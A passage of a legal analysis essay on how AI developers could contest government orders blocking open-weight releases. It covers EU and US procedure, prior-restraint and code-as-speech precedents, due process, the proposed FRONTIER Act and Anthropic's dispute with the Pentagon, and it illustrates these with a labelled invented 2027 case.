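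Developers have stronger rights when the European Commission proposes a fine. The Commission must allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer gets the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but they cannot share it with the company or see the Commission's internal documents. This is much more than Ralls received, and it would work well for a disputed biological finding. Under the regulation, these rights apply only in proceedings for fines, which are less urgent than disputes about release.

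A developer has two months after a decision to bring an action for annulment in the EU's General Court. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its authority. On complex technical questions, the judges look mainly for manifest errors. They have full power to reconsider a fine, so they can examine the penalty more closely than the restriction that led to it. The developer probably could not challenge a scientific panel's alert, because the alert is only a preparatory step towards a decision.

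The closest precedent is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council*. In December 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that Pfizer sold to make farm animals grow faster, because of fears about resistant bacteria. The EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer sued, but the court's president refused to suspend the ban in 1999, and the court upheld it in September 2002. The court held that the EU could act before anyone had proved the danger, but not on pure conjecture. The EU could also depart from its scientists' advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight.

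A lawsuit does not by itself suspend an EU measure. To get a suspension, the developer has to ask for interim relief and show a plausible case, urgency and a balance of interests in its favour. Urgency means serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges generally do not treat lost revenue as irreparable because a company can claim damages later. A small laboratory that would go bankrupt has a better argument than a large one that would lose a product launch. Outsiders who wanted the Commission to be stricter could seldom bring a case, because they have to show that a decision addressed to someone else concerns them directly and individually.

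### What can the developer gain?

American judges weigh four things before granting a stay: the challenger's chance of winning, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, the harm a stay would do to others, and the public interest. Anthropic asked for a stay of the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation, and the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the government's needs in wartime. They agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judgment still came 206 days after the Pentagon's decision.

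If the developer in the invented case received an order on 29 March 2027 and its lawsuit took as long, the court would rule on 21 October. By then, another company might well have published comparable weights. If so, the developer could cite that when asking the authority to lift the order, which would probably be quicker than waiting for the court.

A developer that sues can realistically win a fuller explanation, access to some of the evidence, or a narrower order. The court can also correct an official who has misread the statute. A partial stay could be very valuable to a company that wants to offer a hosted service while the dispute continues. The judge can allow the service, require the developer to keep its filters on, and reverse the arrangement later.

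If a court temporarily suspends an order blocking the release of a model's weights, the developer can publish them the same day. A later ruling cannot recall them, so the temporary ruling will have decided the case, even if the judge had only a few days to read the evidence and thought the developer had a slightly better than even chance of winning.

Courts have faced this problem with secret documents. In 1978 a federal judge ordered the FBI to give the *Providence Journal* records from an illegal wiretap. In 1979 the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, because once the FBI handed over the documents, confidentiality would be "lost for all time". The documents were still secret when the court later ruled for the FBI.

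The same reasoning should make judges very reluctant to stay an order against publishing weights. The APA lets them postpone an agency's action to "preserve status or rights" while they review it, and publication would destroy the status quo. But if no court could ever grant a stay, a developer would be defenceless against an order that was plainly unlawful or made in bad faith.

A short automatic pause would deal with both problems. A statute could say that any ruling allowing publication, whether temporary or final, takes effect only after seven days, and let the appeals court extend the pause if the government has a serious argument. The pause should apply to final rulings too, because a developer that wins at trial can make an appeal pointless just as quickly by publishing. A developer with a harmless model would lose only another week, unless the appeals court extended the pause.

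## Do free speech and due process limit orders against publishing weights?

Even a seven-day pause stops a developer from publishing, and American courts are very suspicious of government orders that do this. The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech, or of the press". If publishing weights is speech, an order against it is a prior restraint, meaning an order that forbids expression before it occurs. If it is only conduct, the government can regulate it much as it regulates selling a chemical. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is speech.

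### The rule against prior restraint

Courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government shows otherwise. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. An evaluator who thinks a model is 60 per cent likely to help novices is far less certain than Stewart's test requires.

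The rule covers orders made in advance, not penalties imposed afterwards. A statutory ban such as California's SB 1047, which the state could have enforced with fines after a release, would therefore have mostly avoided it. The usual justification is that someone punished later has at least been able to speak and gets a full trial. For open weights, the rule therefore favours penalties after release, which protect the public least.

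The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He granted a preliminary injunction.

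About six months later another newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled on the injunction. The decision is therefore not binding precedent. It also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically authorised such injunctions. Even so, a judge facing a well-founded finding of biological risk would probably find the reasoning attractive.

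### Four cases about computer code

The cases on whether code is speech began with encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him an export licence. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes the lawsuit that followed. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Bernstein's source code was protected speech because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel expressly left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, is speech. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but those judges never ruled. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, although other courts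 still cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it told the lower court to consider what the code could do when run. That meant testing the government's restrictions less strictly than if they applied to a newspaper article.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is also still good law, and it helps the government more. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it conveyed.

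In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), a company that wanted to post files for 3D-printing guns asked for an injunction to stop the government from enforcing export rules against it while its case proceeded. The Fifth Circuit refused by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that the company could publish later if it won, whereas files posted now would stay online indefinitely even if it lost. The ruling still stands, though only as a decision about temporary relief, and is the closest match to a developer's request for a stay in an open-weight dispute.

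Export law has since mostly avoided the issue by exempting published software. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable connects this exemption to First Amendment values.

### Are weights more like source code or a machine?

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not protected speech. Programmers read source code, but even a skilled engineer cannot learn what billions of numbers mean by reading them. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make selling padlocks speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights either, since an automated training process produces them.

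The strongest reply is that restricting weights restricts what people can read by using them. Nobody can read an e-book's raw file, but a ban on distributing the file would still restrict the book. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court applied free-speech protection to social media companies' decisions about what to show users. Paradis (2024) thinks laws aimed at language models regulate pure speech and must pass the strictest constitutional test. The Abundance Institute, in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits the department's power to stop people from publishing open models.

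The comparison with a book is good but incomplete, because an author chose the book's words, while a model produces answers that nobody has written. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) concludes that a model's output is not speech, since the model intends nothing, and that users therefore have no right to receive it. The law professor Peter Salib agrees that outputs are not any speaker's protected speech, but he compares models to loudspeakers, which the government may regulate more freely than speech, though not without limit.

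Rozenshtein accepts two exceptions. First, a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. He thinks this seldom matters, because most people use models on the developer's servers. Second, someone might publish weights to make a political point. The First Amendment would then apply, although the government could still win.

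The type of danger may matter as much as the nature of weights. If a model is found able to break into networks by itself, the government can argue, as in *Corley*, that it is regulating what a program does. That argument is harder to make about a biological weapons finding, because the model does its harm by telling a person something. The government would answer that the model also plans, troubleshoots and adapts its help, which no book does. Still, the developer in the invented case would have a better free-speech argument than one whose model was found able to hack networks.

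Recent rulings leave the question open. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's words were speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The ruling binds no other court and concerned a hosted chatbot's answers, not published weights.

### What each answer would mean

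| How a court sees the order | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to protect it |
| It restricts something expressive because of what it does | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a burden not substantially greater than necessary |
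| It regulates conduct | Rational basis, the test for ordinary regulation | A rational connection to a legitimate aim |

Intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely test. It follows *Junger* and *Corley*, and it lets a judge avoid ruling that weights are never speech. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and gave considerable deference to the government's predictions about national security.

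In the invented case, any court would accept preventing a biological attack as a sufficient government interest, and the dispute would be about how well the order fits the danger. An order that blocks the weights but lets the developer launch a hosted service on 31 March should usually survive intermediate scrutiny, because most users could still use the model. An order that also bans the service would be harder to defend if filters made the service safe.

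Under strict scrutiny, a court would examine the evidence much more closely, but the government does not always lose. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods such as petitioning the United Nations. A developer's best argument would be that equally dangerous weights were already online, so the order would protect nobody and could not be necessary.

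### Freedman, Thomas and the clock

Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, was convicted for showing a film in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state agreed that it would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards. A censor may hold back a film only for a short, specified time before a court rules. The court must decide promptly. The censor, rather than the exhibitor, must start the court case and must prove that the film is unprotected.

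The Court later set specific time limits for "short" and "promptly". In a 1971 case about obscene pictures seized by customs officers, it read the statute to require the government to file a case within 14 days and the trial court to decide within 60 days of filing.

The rules are looser for permits that don't depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged a rule that groups of more than 50 people needed a permit to gather in a park. Officials had 14 days to decide, could take 14 more, and had to explain a refusal in writing. The Court held unanimously that *Freedman* did not apply, because the officials were managing park space, not judging what people would say. Such a scheme needs only standards clear enough to guide officials' decisions and let a court review them.

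A rule for AI models falls between the two. The authority doesn't judge a model's politics, so the rule resembles a park permit. But to decide whether a model is dangerous in biology, officials have to read its answers, which is closer to what the censors did. Mark and Scher think weights themselves are probably unprotected, but still classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. They would want a licensing scheme to have clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and a burden on the government. Legislators would be sensible to include all of these, since they are a minor inconvenience compared with having a court strike down the law during an emergency.

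An advisory finding normally needs none of these safeguards, because it doesn't block publication. It can become a restraint if officials use it as a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission told distributors which books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated these supposedly advisory notices as censorship. An official who follows an adverse finding with a reminder of the government's "tools", as Kessler did in general terms in July, takes a similar risk.

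A duty to publish the finding raises a separate issue, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that makes AI developers disclose information about their training data. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to LawAI. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A duty to publish an evaluator's factual results should be easier to defend than a duty to agree with them, and easier still if the law lets the developer state its disagreement.

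A fixed waiting period has the fewest problems of any delay. A 30-day wait is close to the 28 days in *Thomas*, and if the government must go to court before the period ends, as in merger law, the scheme also fits *Freedman* well. A hold that lasts until the authority is satisfied does not fit *Freedman* at all. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the encryption rules partly because some licence decisions had no firm deadline and courts could not review a refusal. Even a hold with a 90-day limit is vulnerable if the developer cannot go to court until the hold ends.

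Requiring approval for every model resembles film censorship more than the other possible bars on publication do, because it also stops models that no evaluator has criticised. An order against one model after an adverse finding is easier to justify, provided a court reviews it soon.

### The FRONTIER Act's 45 days

The FRONTIER Act would probably satisfy *Thomas*. It sets numerical thresholds for death, injury and damage, requires written criteria for lifting an order, and allows review of a final order, although the developer could challenge the unclear meaning of "imminent".

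Under *Freedman* the act has serious weaknesses, since the secretary never has to go to court, the developer normally cannot go there for 45 days, and the judge then has no deadline. Applying the 1971 customs timetable to the invented case shows the difference:

| Step | FRONTIER Act | Customs timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the order | 29 March 2027 | 29 March |
| Case reaches a court | 13 May or later, if the developer sues | 12 April at the latest, because the government must file |
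| Trial court decides | No deadline | 11 June at the latest |

But an objection based on *Freedman* is a constitutional claim, the only kind the act lets courts hear during the 45 days. The act's limit on court review would then be grounds for a claim that courts could hear in that period.

To fix this without allowing publication in the meantime, Congress could keep the provisional order in force but require the secretary to file in court within 14 days and the court to rule within 60 days after that. This would be less convenient for the government, which would have to prepare its evidence faster. But if the government could not explain its case to a judge within two weeks, that would be a reason to doubt the order.

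### What notice and hearing does the developer get?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". This protection may help a developer even if weights are not speech, because an order against publishing them can stop the developer from using valuable property.

The leading due process case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits based on written evidence, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed. It weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far other procedures would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of those procedures.

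In the invented case, the developer's interest is large because it may lose its lead over rivals. The risk of error is also considerable when experts disagree about a trial with novices, and showing the developer the evidence would reduce that risk with little added burden. The government's interest is in preventing a release that it can't reverse. Together, these factors suggest that the developer should get a few days' notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the order, but not a full hearing with witnesses.

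Courts generally require notice and a chance to respond when officials label a company a security risk without showing any special urgency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites an August 2026 decision about Hesai, which the government had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit held that the government must first give notice, disclose the unclassified material and allow a written rebuttal.

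In a real emergency, officials can act before giving notice. The usual example is freezing a suspected terrorist group's bank account, because a warning would let the group move the money. Open weights create the same problem, since a developer can publish them the same day it receives notice. A statute could address this by forbidding publication for, say, five days from the moment of notice. The developer could then reply before officials issued a longer order, and the weights would still be unpublished when officials read the reply.

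A hearing must soon follow an urgent order. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators had suspended a bank president who was under indictment. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Supreme Court accepted this timetable, partly because a grand jury, which was independent of the regulators, had already found grounds for the charges. An outside evaluator's finding could similarly support an AI order, though less convincingly if the evaluator worked for the department issuing the order.

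The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to rule within 30 days of the developer's request, so its timing should satisfy due process. The secretary both issues and reviews the order, which is a weakness in practice, but the Supreme Court has long allowed one agency to investigate and decide. Secret evidence is a greater legal risk to the order, because under *Ralls* the government must show the developer at least the unclassified evidence. The bill seems safer under the Fifth Amendment than under the First.

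### When the order looks like punishment

Officials may not issue an order to punish a developer for its opinions, even if they give proper notice. To prove retaliation, a developer must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took seriously harmful action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The two courts that heard Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech caused the government's action.

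The dispute followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In August 2026 the California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon's memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. It could not, because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions and praised its work for two years, and had raised no supply-chain concern until the argument became public.

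In September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion from the same history. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a share of a $200 million contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal was the cause. The dissenting judge did not reach the free-speech claim but thought the statute did not authorise the action.

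Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) anticipated the difficulty in March. Punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech, but the post described the officials' insults as close to an admission that Anthropic's opinions were part of the reason for the punishment.

Neither ruling has settled the matter. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it reversed rulings for the executive in three earlier cases. The California litigation had already led to an appeal to the Ninth Circuit by April, before the August judgment, according to a brief by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026).

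The record can help show whether an order against publishing weights was retaliation for speech. Suppose the developer's chief executive attacks the president in a speech on 20 March 2027, and the secretary issues the order on 29 March. An independent evaluator's report dated 1 March would be strong evidence that the danger, not the speech, led to the order. It would be much weaker evidence if a rival whose model received the same finding had published its weights without government interference.
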